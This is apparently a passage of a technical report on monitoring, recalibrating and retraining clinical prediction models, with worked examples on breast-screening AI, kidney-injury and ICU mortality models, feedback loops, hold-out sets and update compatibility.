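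The clearest evidence that new software can change how a model ranks patients comes from ultrasound. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025), Cai, Golatta and colleagues used measurements of breast-lump stiffness taken with both old and new software in the same 385 patients. They had trained their models on data from the old software. With the new software, the AUROC of two models rose, from 0.90 to 0.94 and from 0.87 to 0.93, but that of a third fell from 0.89 to 0.85, and no new threshold could reverse that fall. The result may not carry over to mammography, because the models were simple and the new software measured very stiff lumps better.

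Resetting the threshold is still a sensible first response to a jump in recalls. Kelly and colleagues expect it to be enough for moderate changes, but think a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining. A hospital that resets the threshold should treat the fix as provisional until it has enough cancer cases to check it.

To check whether the new software changes which women the AI recalls, a hospital could process the same raw images with the old and new versions, run the AI on both sets and compare the results. This would be faster than waiting for cancer outcomes, but it would not show which selection of women was better. The hospital would have to save some raw images before the upgrade, because the NHS screening programme does not routinely store them, according to *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*.

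### What the hospital has to track

Mia's version never changed, so knowing it would not have helped Grampian explain the jump. A hospital also needs to record which machine took each image, which software processed it and with what settings. Much of this is already in the image file, though Goldring and colleagues warn that hospitals do not fill in every field consistently and that manufacturers put some details in their own fields. Some suppliers also adjust the processing to suit local preferences, so radiologists who ask for a sharper picture could unknowingly change the AI's scores.

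Models that read patient records need a similar log of laboratory methods and record codes. Toronto's switch to a new troponin test shows why the method matters. If a hospital files a test under a new code, a model that looks for the old code may treat the result as missing. The log should still include the AI's version, because supplier updates can change scores too. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes a new version of a screening AI that gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening, with no change for interval cancers.

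Clinicians in Grampian had little direct control over the X-ray machines' software or the AI's thresholds, because Hologic made the machines and Kheiron supplied the thresholds. Letting hospitals set their own thresholds would give them more say, but the Aberdeen researchers think many would lack the data or expertise, and suggest a national system for setting thresholds and checking quality. Hospitals can at least require staff to report scanner upgrades to whoever oversees the AI. The recall rate tripled without an update to Mia, so a committee that reviewed only Mia's updates would have had nothing to review.

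## A kidney-injury model: deciding when and how much to update

In Grampian, each jump in recalls followed a software upgrade with a known date. Drift is often slower and has no obvious starting point, so a hospital has to decide when a model has become bad enough to change and how large the change should be. Sharon Davis and her colleagues at Vanderbilt University Medical Center have studied both decisions, partly with a model that predicts kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation.

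In cardiac catheterisation, a doctor threads a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart and usually injects a dye that shows up on X-rays. The dye can damage the kidneys. The model estimates each patient's risk of this injury, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) can use it to compare results across its national network of hospitals. The sum of the risks for a hospital's patients is the expected number of injuries. The observed-to-expected ratio is the actual number divided by the expected number, so a ratio below 1 means the hospital had fewer injuries than expected for its patients.

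Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Machine learning aids injury prevention in cardiac cath labs* (2023) describes a trial with 4,517 patients, 510 of whom had a kidney injury, in which catheterisation teams could see their ratio every month. Staff can reduce the risk by giving fluids and limiting the dye, and each team chose its own changes. A badly calibrated model would make this feedback misleading, because a team might see a good ratio and conclude it had nothing to fix.

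### The same model under three policies

*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) compares three policies: leaving the model alone, retraining it every year, and monitoring its calibration to decide when and how to update it. The comparison used VA records of 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019, the six years after the model was developed.

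| Policy | Updates in six years | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 0.75 |
| Yearly retraining | Five retrainings | 0.94 |
| Updating triggered by monitoring | One retraining, two recalibrations | 1.01 |

The original model predicted four injuries for every three that occurred, which made most of the VA's 18 regions look better than they were. For example, a region with 90 injuries for every 100 predicted would have 20% more than average for its patients, because the national average was 75, yet it would appear to be doing better than expected. Under either updating policy, 16 regions performed as expected and two had more injuries than predicted, by a growing margin.

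The policy with fewer updates was better calibrated, perhaps because it used data from more years. According to Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, yearly retraining built each new model from the previous year's data alone, while the triggered policy also drew on earlier data. If injuries are becoming less common, a model built on last year's patients will also overpredict slightly, which would fit the ratio of 0.94.

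The two updating policies differed little in practice, since both found two underperforming regions. The stronger argument for monitoring is that it led to three model changes instead of five, and only one of the three altered how the model weighed its inputs.

The VA's purpose also determined where to update the model. If each region had recalibrated it on its own patients, every ratio would have moved back towards 1 and the two weak regions would no longer have stood out. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) therefore recommends central maintenance for models that compare hospitals, and more local maintenance for models that guide the care of individual patients. National recalibration has a similar drawback. If every hospital improved its care, perhaps because of the model's feedback, recalibration would lower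 the expected number of injuries and hide the improvement.

### The recalibration formula

Recalibration works on the log-odds of a risk. The odds are the risk divided by one minus the risk, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number, here −1.39. The formula is:

**new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds**

The number *a* shifts all the predictions up or down, and *b* spreads them out or pulls them together. Course slides from the University of California, San Francisco show the simplest version, which fixes *b* at 1 and estimates only *a* from recent patients.

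Imagine that patients whom a model scores at 20% now fall ill only 10% of the time. A 10% risk has log-odds of −2.20, so with *b* at 1, *a* has to be −2.20 + 1.39 = −0.81. Applying the same shift to other patients gives:

| Old risk | Old log-odds | New log-odds | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.39 | −2.20 | 10% |
| 30% | −0.85 | −1.66 | 16% |
| 36% | −0.58 | −1.39 | 20% |
| 60% | 0.41 | −0.41 | 40% |

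The patients' ranking stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But if the system alerts staff at 20%, patients who used to score between 20% and 36% no longer trigger an alert.

Whether those alerts should disappear depends on why the hospital chose 20%. If clinicians wanted to act on patients whose actual risk was at least 20%, the threshold should stay at 20%, because the lost alerts were for patients whose risk the model had exaggerated. If they chose 20% because the ward could handle that many alerts, they could lower the threshold to 10% and flag exactly the same patients as before. The formula can't determine which threshold is right, so clinicians need to hear about a recalibration before it takes effect.

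Estimating *b* as well helps when predictions are too extreme. With *a* at 0 and *b* at 0.5, a risk of 10% becomes 25% and a risk of 90% becomes 75%. Any positive *b* keeps patients in the same order of risk.

Neither version can correct every model. In simulations, Elayan and colleagues adapted models to a new group of patients. Estimating only *a* worked poorly when the inputs related differently to the outcome in that group, while estimating both numbers made calibration less stable.

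### From monitoring to an alarm

A hospital can't tell from one patient whether a 20% prediction was right, because the patient either has a kidney injury or doesn't. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, get around this with a dynamic calibration curve, a running estimate of how often patients with each score currently have the outcome. For each patient, the monitoring software does the following:

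1. It stores the model's prediction, say 20%, and waits for the outcome.
2. When the outcome is known, it moves the curve slightly towards it, so the curve gradually follows recent patients.
3. It reads from the curve how often patients with that score now have the outcome. If the answer is 12%, the calibration error is eight percentage points.
4. It adds this error to a list of past errors and checks whether errors have recently become larger.

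The check in the last step uses adaptive windowing, or Adwin, which divides the list into older and newer patients at many points and compares the average error on each side. Suppose a list of 5,000 patients has an average error of one point among the first 3,800 and four points among the last 1,200. If a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, the software raises an alarm and drops the first 3,800. The hospital then updates the model using the remaining 1,200, who reflect current conditions. Davis's team made the check one-sided, so it ignores drops in error.

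Nobody has to decide in advance how far back the data should go, which is otherwise difficult. A short window helps the model adapt to a fast change but may have too few patients to fit an update, while a long one includes patients from before the change. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a COVID-19 model whose developers chose the most recent 2,000 patients.

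The alarm can respond only once patients' outcomes are known. Kidney injury shows up soon after the procedure, whereas the breast-screening services had to wait up to three years to learn about some cancers.

### Choosing the smallest adequate update

An alarm shows that calibration has worsened, but the hospital still has to choose an update. Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Prediction Model Performance Updating Protocols*, consider five options, from the smallest change to the largest:

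- keep the current model
- estimate *a* only
- estimate *a* and *b*
- fit a curve in place of the straight line in the formula, so that low and high risks can receive different corrections
- retrain the model

Retraining will often look like the best option when the model is tested on the same patients used to retrain it. The team's testing procedure therefore fits each updating option to repeated random samples of recent patients and tests it on patients outside the sample. It then recommends the simplest option whose accuracy is not clearly worse than that of more complex ones. The procedure doesn't depend on the model's internal workings, so it can be used for machine learning as well as regression.

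Davis, Greevy and colleagues tried the procedure on simulated patients, where they knew what had changed (*A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, 2019).

| What changed | Usual recommendation |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Keep the model |
| The mix of patients | Keep the model or recalibrate slightly |
| How common the outcome is | Estimate *a* only |
| How the inputs relate to the outcome | Retrain |

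These choices are sensible, but the preference for simplicity is a drawback in small hospitals. With few patients, the procedure can rarely detect that retraining is better, so it may keep selecting recalibration for a model that needs new weights. The VA had about 15,000 catheterisations a year, or roughly 840 per region, and a single hospital would have far fewer.

The amount of recent data used can also change the recommendation, and so the model a hospital ends up with. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel applied an older procedure of this type, Vergouwe's (2017) closed test for regression models, to survival after lung transplants. They checked the model every quarter for six years. With only the latest quarter's data, the test recommended retraining at five of the 24 checks and no update at 12. With two quarters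 of data, it never recommended retraining and recommended no update at 16.

Sometimes an alarm should not lead to an update. Vanderbilt runs its own suicide-risk model, and in February 2021 the number of patients staff must screen to find one true case jumped from a monthly median of 19 to 136. Davis, Walsh and Matheny traced the increase to a decision to use the model on a much broader group of patients. Among the original group, the median was still 22. The hospital needed to decide whether screening the new patients was worth the effort, and retraining could not have settled that.

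A small drift can also be statistically significant without affecting anyone's care. An error of three points matters more for a patient near the alert threshold than for one far below it, but standard drift alarms weight both errors equally. Clinicians can say which range of risk guides their decisions, and developers can then give errors in that range more weight.

A hospital that buys its model may not be free to update it. Davis, Walsh and Matheny note that some licences forbid customers to recalibrate or retrain a model, so they can only report problems to the supplier or pause the tool. They also want developers to tell users about every update. The American College of Surgeons does this for its surgical risk calculator with a banner that describes recent changes and asks for feedback.

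### Retraining every week

*Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite approach, frequent retraining on a fixed schedule. It uses data from 409,307 emergency visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia between July 2018 and June 2024. When a child arrives, the model estimates the probability of admission. The hospital could add up these probabilities to estimate how many beds it needs that day. The researchers simulated five years of use with ten schedules, from weekly retraining to none.

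| Retraining | AUROC | Average daily error, beds |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every two months | 0.841 | 2.88 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 0.843 | 5.86 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

Retraining improved calibration much more than ranking. The model retrained every three years ranked children as well as the one retrained weekly, but its bed estimates were more than twice as far off. Without retraining, the daily error reached 10.6 beds in 2024, more than a quarter of daily admissions, because the model predicted too few. Its AUROC had also fallen, from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799.

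The difference in Brier score is smaller, 0.113 with weekly retraining and 0.123 without. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an admission, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. Predicting the overall admission rate of 20% for every child would score about 0.16. The score reflects both ranking and calibration, but much of it comes from unavoidable uncertainty about individual children, which can hide a consistent error in the total. A separate measure of calibration error rose from 0.031 to 0.052.

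Williams and colleagues recommend retraining at least monthly and call the monthly schedule non-inferior to the weekly one. The evidence is slightly weaker than this claim, because they found no significant difference between the schedules but set no non-inferiority margin (the largest acceptable loss of performance). Still, the monthly schedule added only 0.16 beds to the average error, which is unlikely to matter to hospital managers.

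The study did not test recalibration alone. Recalibration might have fixed most of the problem for the model retrained every three years, since that model's ranking was still good. But recalibration could not have restored the AUROC that the never-retrained model had lost by 2024. The Perth result is compatible with the VA's because both models needed correcting as conditions changed, and only the VA study compared retraining with smaller corrections.

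The timing of retraining seems to matter as well as its frequency. Retraining every three months produced a slightly larger bed error than retraining every six, and yearly retraining did slightly worse than retraining every two years. These differences may be due to chance, or to when each retraining happened relative to the large change in early 2022, when COVID-19 cases peaked in Western Australia. Williams and colleagues suggest that future systems could retrain when the bed error exceeds a set limit, with monthly retraining as a possible minimum.

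One retraining took about five minutes on four high-end graphics processors, so computing power is not much of an obstacle. The larger burden of a weekly schedule would be checking 52 new versions a year. Frequent changes might be tolerable in a tool that only forecasts total bed demand, since no doctor has to learn how it scores a particular kind of patient. But the model has never been used live, so its effect on bed management is unknown.

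### When an update helps some patients more than others

An update that improves a model's average performance may not help every group of patients. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for fairness drift, in which a model's performance changes differently in different groups. They used data from 1.7 million operations at VA hospitals to study three models, which predicted death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They trained the models on patients treated in 2013 and tracked the models' performance to 2023, with and without updates triggered by monitoring.

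The procedure could recalibrate the models but not retrain them. Over ten years, it recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times, always using all patients together. These updates corrected calibration drift in every model, for both Black and White patients. They also restored the readmission model's accuracy, the share of patients it classified correctly, but reduced its sensitivity below the 2013 level. Readmissions had become less common, so recalibration probably lowered many scores below the threshold, as in the 20% alert example.

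Updating had mixed effects on differences in accuracy between patient groups. The original pneumonia model lost accuracy for both Black and White patients, but more for Black patients. Updating improved accuracy for both groups but did not close the gap. The gap in accuracy between women and men grew in all three original models. Updating returned the gap almost to its starting size in the readmission model, limited its growth in the mortality model and had no detectable effect on it in the pneumonia model.

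About 91% of the operations were on men, so men largely determined each recalibration. This can harm women. Suppose that among patients scored at 20%, men now develop kidney injury 10% of the time, while women still develop it 20% of the time. If 91% of these patients are men, the overall rate is about 11%, and recalibration gives everyone that score. The new score is nearly right for the men but about half the women's actual risk, which the old score had matched. If the alert threshold were 20%, the system would stop flagging these women.

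Without updates, the real pneumonia model's calibration stayed stable for women and got worse for men, so the gap between them narrowed. Updating improved calibration more for men than for women, which left a wider gap in later years than not updating. A hospital that judged fairness only by the gap would therefore favor the model that was less reliable for men, so it should also look at performance in each group.

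The choice of measure matters too. In 2013, the pneumonia model was nine percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower, with wide uncertainty. Pneumonia was less common among women, so using the same threshold for both sexes correctly cleared a larger share of healthy women but missed a larger share of those who became ill. A hospital that wants to catch pneumonia would care more about sensitivity.

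Davis, Dorn and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many measures without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the trends could be due to chance. The updates had a clear benefit overall, so the results are a reason to test each update separately in the main patient groups before release rather than to stop updating. This testing is difficult for small groups. The national VA data had too few patients who were neither Black nor White to follow them by race from quarter to quarter, and most hospitals would need to pool their records with others to check even the larger groups.

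## Retraining on patients whose care the model has influenced

Monitoring at the VA compared each prediction with what later happened to the patient. Once staff act on a model's alerts, that comparison becomes harder to interpret, because a good alert can prevent the event it predicted.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk of deteriorating. Without an alert, 40 of them would deteriorate. Staff check all 100 and treat them early, so only 20 deteriorate. The hospital's records then contain 100 patients with worrying test results, of whom 20 deteriorated. A model retrained on these records will give similar patients a 20% risk.

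The records are accurate, and 20% is the right figure for patients who receive an alert and early treatment. But to decide whether to act, staff need to know the risk without the alert. If the alert threshold is 30%, the retrained model will stop flagging these patients, they will no longer get early treatment, and the deterioration rate will return to 40 in every 100. Recalibration can cause the same harm because it also fits predictions to recorded outcomes.

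Repeated retraining can also settle on a score that matches observed outcomes but misstates patients' risk without treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of an event is 50% without treatment and 10% with it, and whose doctor treats more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%. The doctor then gives milder treatment than the patient needs, and the score appears perfectly calibrated because 30% of such patients have the event.

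### Retraining in simulated intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the damage using records from Mount Sinai's hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study covered 130,000 critical care admissions, according to Mount Sinai's announcement of its publication in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (*What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, 2023).

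The main simulation used a model that predicts death after admission to intensive care in Boston. The researchers divided the records into ten periods of equal length, trained the model on one period and applied it to the next. They then changed the recorded outcome to survival for a fixed share of the flagged patients who had died, as if staff had acted on the alert and saved them. They retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. After each retraining, they reset the threshold so that the model caught 90% of deaths.

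| Share of flagged deaths prevented | Average specificity | False alarms per 1,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 400 |
| 5% | 0.48 | 520 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 590 |

When only 5% of flagged deaths were prevented, the AUROC after one retraining was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when the model did not influence care. Performance levelled off after two or three retrainings, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

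Surprisingly, the first 5% does more damage than the next 45%. One likely reason is that the simulation also included neglect. The researchers assumed that staff would pay less attention to patients with low scores, and that 1% of these patients who had actually survived would die as a result. In a group of 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, preventing 5% of the flagged deaths would save four or five people, while about five would die from neglect. Deaths among low-risk patients are hard to predict, so a model that must catch 90% of all deaths has to flag many more people to include them. Vaid and colleagues maintain that retraining harms a model even without neglect, but neglect may explain much of the drop at 5%.

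An older model can also distort the data used to train a new one. In a second simulation, the hospital used a model to predict kidney injury and then built another to predict death. The new model's training data included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them linked to a kidney injury. When using the first model prevented half of the injuries it correctly flagged, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the data. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54.

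The third simulation ran both models at once and assumed that acting on one model's prediction made the other's prediction out of date. This had little effect when staff acted on 10% of correct warnings. When they acted on 75%, the share of predictions that were both current and correct fell from 45% to 33% for kidney injury and from 49% to 35% for death. The real drop is probably smaller, because the simulation treats every outdated prediction as useless, even though protecting a patient's kidneys may barely change the risk of death. Vaid and colleagues recommend issuing new predictions after every change in treatment. CHARTwatch already comes fairly close to this by rescoring patients every hour.

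### False alarms that become recorded cases

Feedback can also make patients look sicker than they were. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. The doctor trusts the prediction and gives palliative care, which relieves symptoms without trying to cure, and the patient dies. The record now supports the prediction, so retraining makes the model more likely to predict death for similar patients.

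The researchers simulated this with 31,269 patients from the same Boston hospital. A model updated every year did much better than one that was never updated when there was no feedback, but worse when doctors always followed the model's predictions. In another test, the false positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update, while the AUROC stayed stable. The patients remained in roughly the same order of risk, but more and more of them crossed the threshold.

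In the simulations, retraining on only the latest year's data was among the worst policies, because it discarded the older records that the model had not affected. This conflicts with the usual advice for drift. Adaptive windowing, which drops earlier patients' records after a change, could discard the only data a hospital has that is unaffected by the model. The false positive rate rose more slowly when the simulated clinicians sometimes relied on their own judgement, so doctors who overrule bad predictions may also protect the next version of the model.

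Adam and colleagues call their analysis a worst case. It assumes that every false alarm a doctor trusts leads to a death, whereas most hospital alerts lead to more care. The feedback loop is more plausible where the staff's response helps define the outcome, as with the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a Sepsis-3 diagnosis.

### Why a useful model can look worse

Treatment distorts monitoring as well as retraining. In the example of 100 flagged patients, the share who deteriorate falls from 40% to 20% because the alerts work. A hospital that tracks only that share would conclude that the model had become half as good.

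CHARTwatch's alerts may have changed the outcomes the model was predicting. A smaller share of alerted patients were true positives than the Toronto team had expected, possibly in part because early treatment prevented some deaths and transfers to intensive care. The alerts could also have led doctors to transfer more patients, which would have raised the share, so the figures alone cannot show how much early treatment lowered it.

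In *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment within five days or discharges the patient without one. The researchers made the model less accurate at a known point and measured how quickly different monitoring methods detected the drop.

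A monitoring method that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to detect a change that affected every patient, partly because treatment had already lowered the share of flagged patients who were readmitted. In other situations it was one of the slowest. Methods that accounted for treatment were more dependable, and the best of them looked for groups of patients for whom the predictions were too extreme. Assigning follow-up at random sped up detection in some cases and slowed it in others, so a hospital would not always need an experiment to monitor a model.

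Even a correct estimate of the model's accuracy doesn't show whether acting on its predictions helps patients. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends comparing care guided by the model with usual care. If a randomised trial isn't possible, researchers can analyse existing records using the plan they would have followed in the trial.

### Evidence from working hospitals

The losses that Vaid, Adam, Feng and their colleagues report all come from simulations. These show that feedback can damage a model under certain assumptions, but not how often it does so in practice. The effect should be weak where staff ignore the alerts or treatment rarely changes the outcome, because the model then has little effect on patients and so on the data used to retrain it.

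*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) discusses SPARRA, a model already in use that estimates the risk that a patient in Scotland will need emergency hospital admission within a year. GPs can see the scores and offer closer follow-up to patients at high risk. Chislett and colleagues say this could cause later versions to underestimate risk, but a potential error is weaker evidence than a measured one.

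The Epic sepsis model could have the same problem. Hospitals trained version 2 on their own patients, and where version 1 was already in use, its alerts may have influenced those patients' care. Version 2 performed better than version 1 when the two were compared, but live alerts also influenced the care of the patients in that test, so the comparison could not show whether version 2 underestimates the risk of patients who receive no alert.

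### Recording and modelling what staff did

The simplest remedy is to record which patients triggered an alert and what staff did about it. The hospital can then remove the affected patients from the training data or mark them in the model's input. Vaid and colleagues tried both. In their retraining simulation, neither fully restored specificity, and in their kidney-injury simulation, neither helped noticeably once the first model was preventing many injuries. Removing patients also leaves fewer examples of serious illness to learn from. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, by contrast, removing every flagged patient from the new data worked almost as well as removing only those with false labels.

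These methods assume that the record shows how the alert influenced care. A doctor might have ordered the same antibiotics without the alert, and a nurse who has seen an alert may watch a patient more closely without writing it down. Chislett and colleagues doubt that hospitals can separate a score's influence from everything else that went into a decision.

A more ambitious remedy is to train the model to predict each patient's risk without treatment. Suppose staff treat 80 of the 100 flagged patients and leave 20 untreated. If the two groups were equally ill beforehand, about eight of the 20 will deteriorate, and the model can recover the original risk of 40%. But the patients doctors leave untreated tend to be those who look well. If only three of the 20 deteriorate, the estimate is 15%, even lower than the 20% from ordinary retraining.

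Statisticians can correct for the effect of treatment on outcomes by giving more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. The correction works only if the records include everything that affected both the decision to treat and the outcome, such as how ill a patient looked. It also requires some untreated patients at every level of risk. If the model is accurate, few high-risk patients go untreated, because doctors learn to treat nearly everyone it flags.

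### Leaving some patients without a score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a hold-out set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom doctors receive no score. These patients can still have any treatment their doctors would normally offer. The hospital retrains the model on this group alone and uses the new version for everyone else. The model then learns the risk under usual care without the score, which is necessary for showing where a score would add something.

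The group treated without the model must be large enough to train a good replacement, but patients in it lose the benefit of the current model. In an invented example, doctors could use a score in treating 100,000 patients. Going without a score causes ten extra bad outcomes per 1,000 patients. Errors in a score trained on 1,000 patients cause two extra bad outcomes per 1,000, and this rate is inversely proportional to the size of the training group.

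| Patients without a score | Extra bad outcomes among them | Extra bad outcomes among the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 198 | 208 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 38 | 88 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 8 | 208 |

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under similar assumptions, using a hold-out set eventually gives better overall results than either never updating or retraining on everyone. Training on more patients reduces random error but doesn't remove the bias from treated patients. The proof assumes that conditions change gradually and that a more accurate score leads to better care. In practice, doctors may learn from the model which patients to worry about and apply that to the hold-out patients, who have no scores. Randomising whole hospitals or practices instead of individuals would reduce this problem, but the chosen sites may not represent the rest.

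A staggered release is a temporary version of the same idea. Sites start using the model in random order, and those still waiting provide data from usual care. Chislett and colleagues cite a trial in Wales that introduced a model for emergency admissions to general practices in this way. The clean data stop when the last site joins. The method also works less well for an update, because the waiting sites are still using the old version. (Hospitals also stagger releases for safety, which is a separate purpose.)

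Randomisation can also test whether a feedback loop exists. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, assign predictions at random and compare the outcomes. By their formula, detecting a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 20% requires at least 41 patients per group, while detecting one between 5% and 4% requires at least about 3,300. Tests of these sizes would still miss the effect about half the time. The method only detects feedback, and giving patients random predictions would be hard to justify on a ward. Randomly showing or hiding real alerts would be less misleading, but it raises the same objection as a hold-out set.

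### The objection to withholding alerts

Doctors who can see a useful score should use it, and patients would reasonably expect them to. Withholding the score exposes some patients to harm for the benefit of others, usually without their consent. Asking for consent would respect their choice, but volunteers may differ from other patients, and a model trained on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

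The argument for a hold-out set is that the alternatives also harm patients. If the hospital never updates the model, or retrains it on patients the model has already helped, the resulting errors can affect everyone who receives a score. A hold-out set limits the harm to a smaller group, whose doctors can still use their own judgement and every available treatment.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly a missed warning can cause harm. Chislett and colleagues think a hold-out set could be acceptable for SPARRA, because an emergency admission within a year is seldom imminent and the score is a small part of a GP's decision. They consider a hold-out set for the Epic sepsis model a gross violation of research ethics, with or without consent, because a missed case can kill within hours and the patients are too ill to consent freely. Unfortunately, feedback is also likely to be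 strong in such cases, because an alert that saves lives changes many outcomes.

The objection to withholding a model's output is weaker before anyone knows whether the model helps. The first version of the Epic sepsis model ranked patients so poorly at Michigan that withholding its alerts might have done them little harm. Hospitals can therefore collect clean data most easily at the start, through a silent trial or a randomised launch, and should keep those records for later updates. The records will become outdated as patients and treatments change. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that if a model has by then proved too valuable to withhold, the hospital will have to make do with a less accurate score.

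## An intensive-care mortality model: how a more accurate version can mislead its users

Even if a hospital has clean data and its retrained model is more accurate, the new version can lead to worse decisions. Doctors and nurses who work with a tool for months learn which of its outputs to trust. An update can cause the tool to make new mistakes on the kinds of patients for whom they have stopped checking its outputs.

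### Learning where a tool fails

Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019) describes a doctor who finds a diagnostic model most helpful with her older patients. An update makes the model more accurate overall but adds mistakes among older patients, which the doctor doesn't know about. Suppose she sees 1,000 patients with each version. She accepts every prediction for the 200 older patients, but checks the predictions for the 800 younger ones herself and catches nine in ten of the mistakes.

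| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model's mistakes, older patients | 10 | 30 |
| Model's mistakes, younger patients | 80 | 16 |
| Model's accuracy | 91% | 95% |
| Mistakes left after the doctor's checks | 18 | 32 |

In this example, the new version makes about half as many mistakes, but the doctor, who had learned to use the old version well, misses many more of them. If she knew what had changed, she could check the older patients too, and would miss about five. The update would help a less careful doctor who caught only half of the mistakes among younger patients, because the number missed would fall from 50 to 38.

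### An experiment on a simulated assembly line

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested whether people respond to updates this way. They built CAJA, an online platform where participants work through items on an imaginary assembly line with advice from an AI. CAJA recruits paid workers through crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task needs no specialist knowledge, so success depends largely on learning when the AI is wrong and should be overridden.

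At round 75, the researchers replaced the AI with a more accurate one. Some participants received a compatible update, which kept the old version's correct answers, and their human-AI teams benefited from the extra accuracy. Others received an update that made mistakes on cases the old version had got right, and their teams' performance fell. Hatherley (2025) notes in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* that team performance returned to its earlier level once participants had learned how the new version behaved.

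The experiment did not test clinicians at work, so it can't show how large the drop would be on a ward. Clinicians can use their own knowledge to catch bad advice, which should make the drop smaller. But recovery could take far longer in a hospital, because CAJA's participants saw many similar items in quick succession, while a doctor may see a particular kind of patient once a month and learn the outcome much later.

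### Two measures of compatibility

Bansal and colleagues measure a new version's compatibility with the old one using backwards trust compatibility, which is the share of the patients the old version classified correctly that the new version also classifies correctly. The measure requires an alert threshold or some other cut-off, because a predicted risk of 30% can be judged right or wrong only after somebody decides which risks count as a positive prediction.

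In *Updating Clinical Risk Stratification Models Using Rank-Based Compatibility*, Ötles, Denton and Wiens (2023) propose a second measure, rank-based compatibility, that needs no threshold. Like the AUROC, it uses pairs of patients, one who had the outcome and one who did not. It is the share of pairs the old version ordered correctly that the new version also orders correctly.

Their example has 11 patients, who form 30 such pairs:

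| | Old version correct | New version correct | Old correct results that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients classified | 9 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Pairs ordered | 26 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 25 of 26 (96%) |

The new version corrects both of the old version's classification errors but makes a new one. It also corrects three of the four pairs that the old version ordered wrongly, but gets one wrong that the old version had right. A hospital that approved updates on overall performance would see that classification and ordering had both improved, but would not see the new mistakes.

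The two measures can give very different results. In another example from Ötles and colleagues, both versions rank every pair correctly, so rank-based compatibility is 100%. But the first measure gives 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on where the hospital sets the new version's threshold.

Recalibrating a model can lower its scores and stop some correct alerts, yet rank-based compatibility stays perfect because patients keep their order. Ötles and colleagues suggest the threshold-based measure for tools that send alerts and the rank-based measure where the cut-off varies, as when a doctor's decision to admit a patient depends on how full the emergency department is.

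### How low compatibility can fall

Better ranking limits how many old results an update can reverse, but the limit is loose. If both versions do better than chance and the new one ranks at least as well as the old, then:

**lowest possible compatibility = (old AUROC + new AUROC − 1) / old AUROC**

For an update that raises the AUROC from 0.80 to 0.85, this gives 0.65 / 0.80, or 0.81. Out of 100 pairs, the old version orders 80 correctly and the new version orders 15 incorrectly. In the worst case, the old version ordered all 15 of those correctly, so the new version keeps only 65 of the 80. In the best case, it keeps all 80.

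If the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, the new version would correctly order about 85% of the pairs that the old version ordered correctly, the same share as for any other pairs. Real updates usually do better because both versions learn from similar patients. The ordinary updates that Ötles and colleagues selected in intensive care had a compatibility of about 0.95.

### Training an update to keep correct rankings

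Ötles and colleagues tried to improve on this with MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from Boston. Their models, all logistic regressions, used data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. They assigned 1,000 patients to the original model, 5,000 to the updates and 2,577 to testing.

Training normally minimises cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives a lower probability to what actually happened. Ötles and colleagues add a second penalty for reversing pairs that the original model had ordered correctly:

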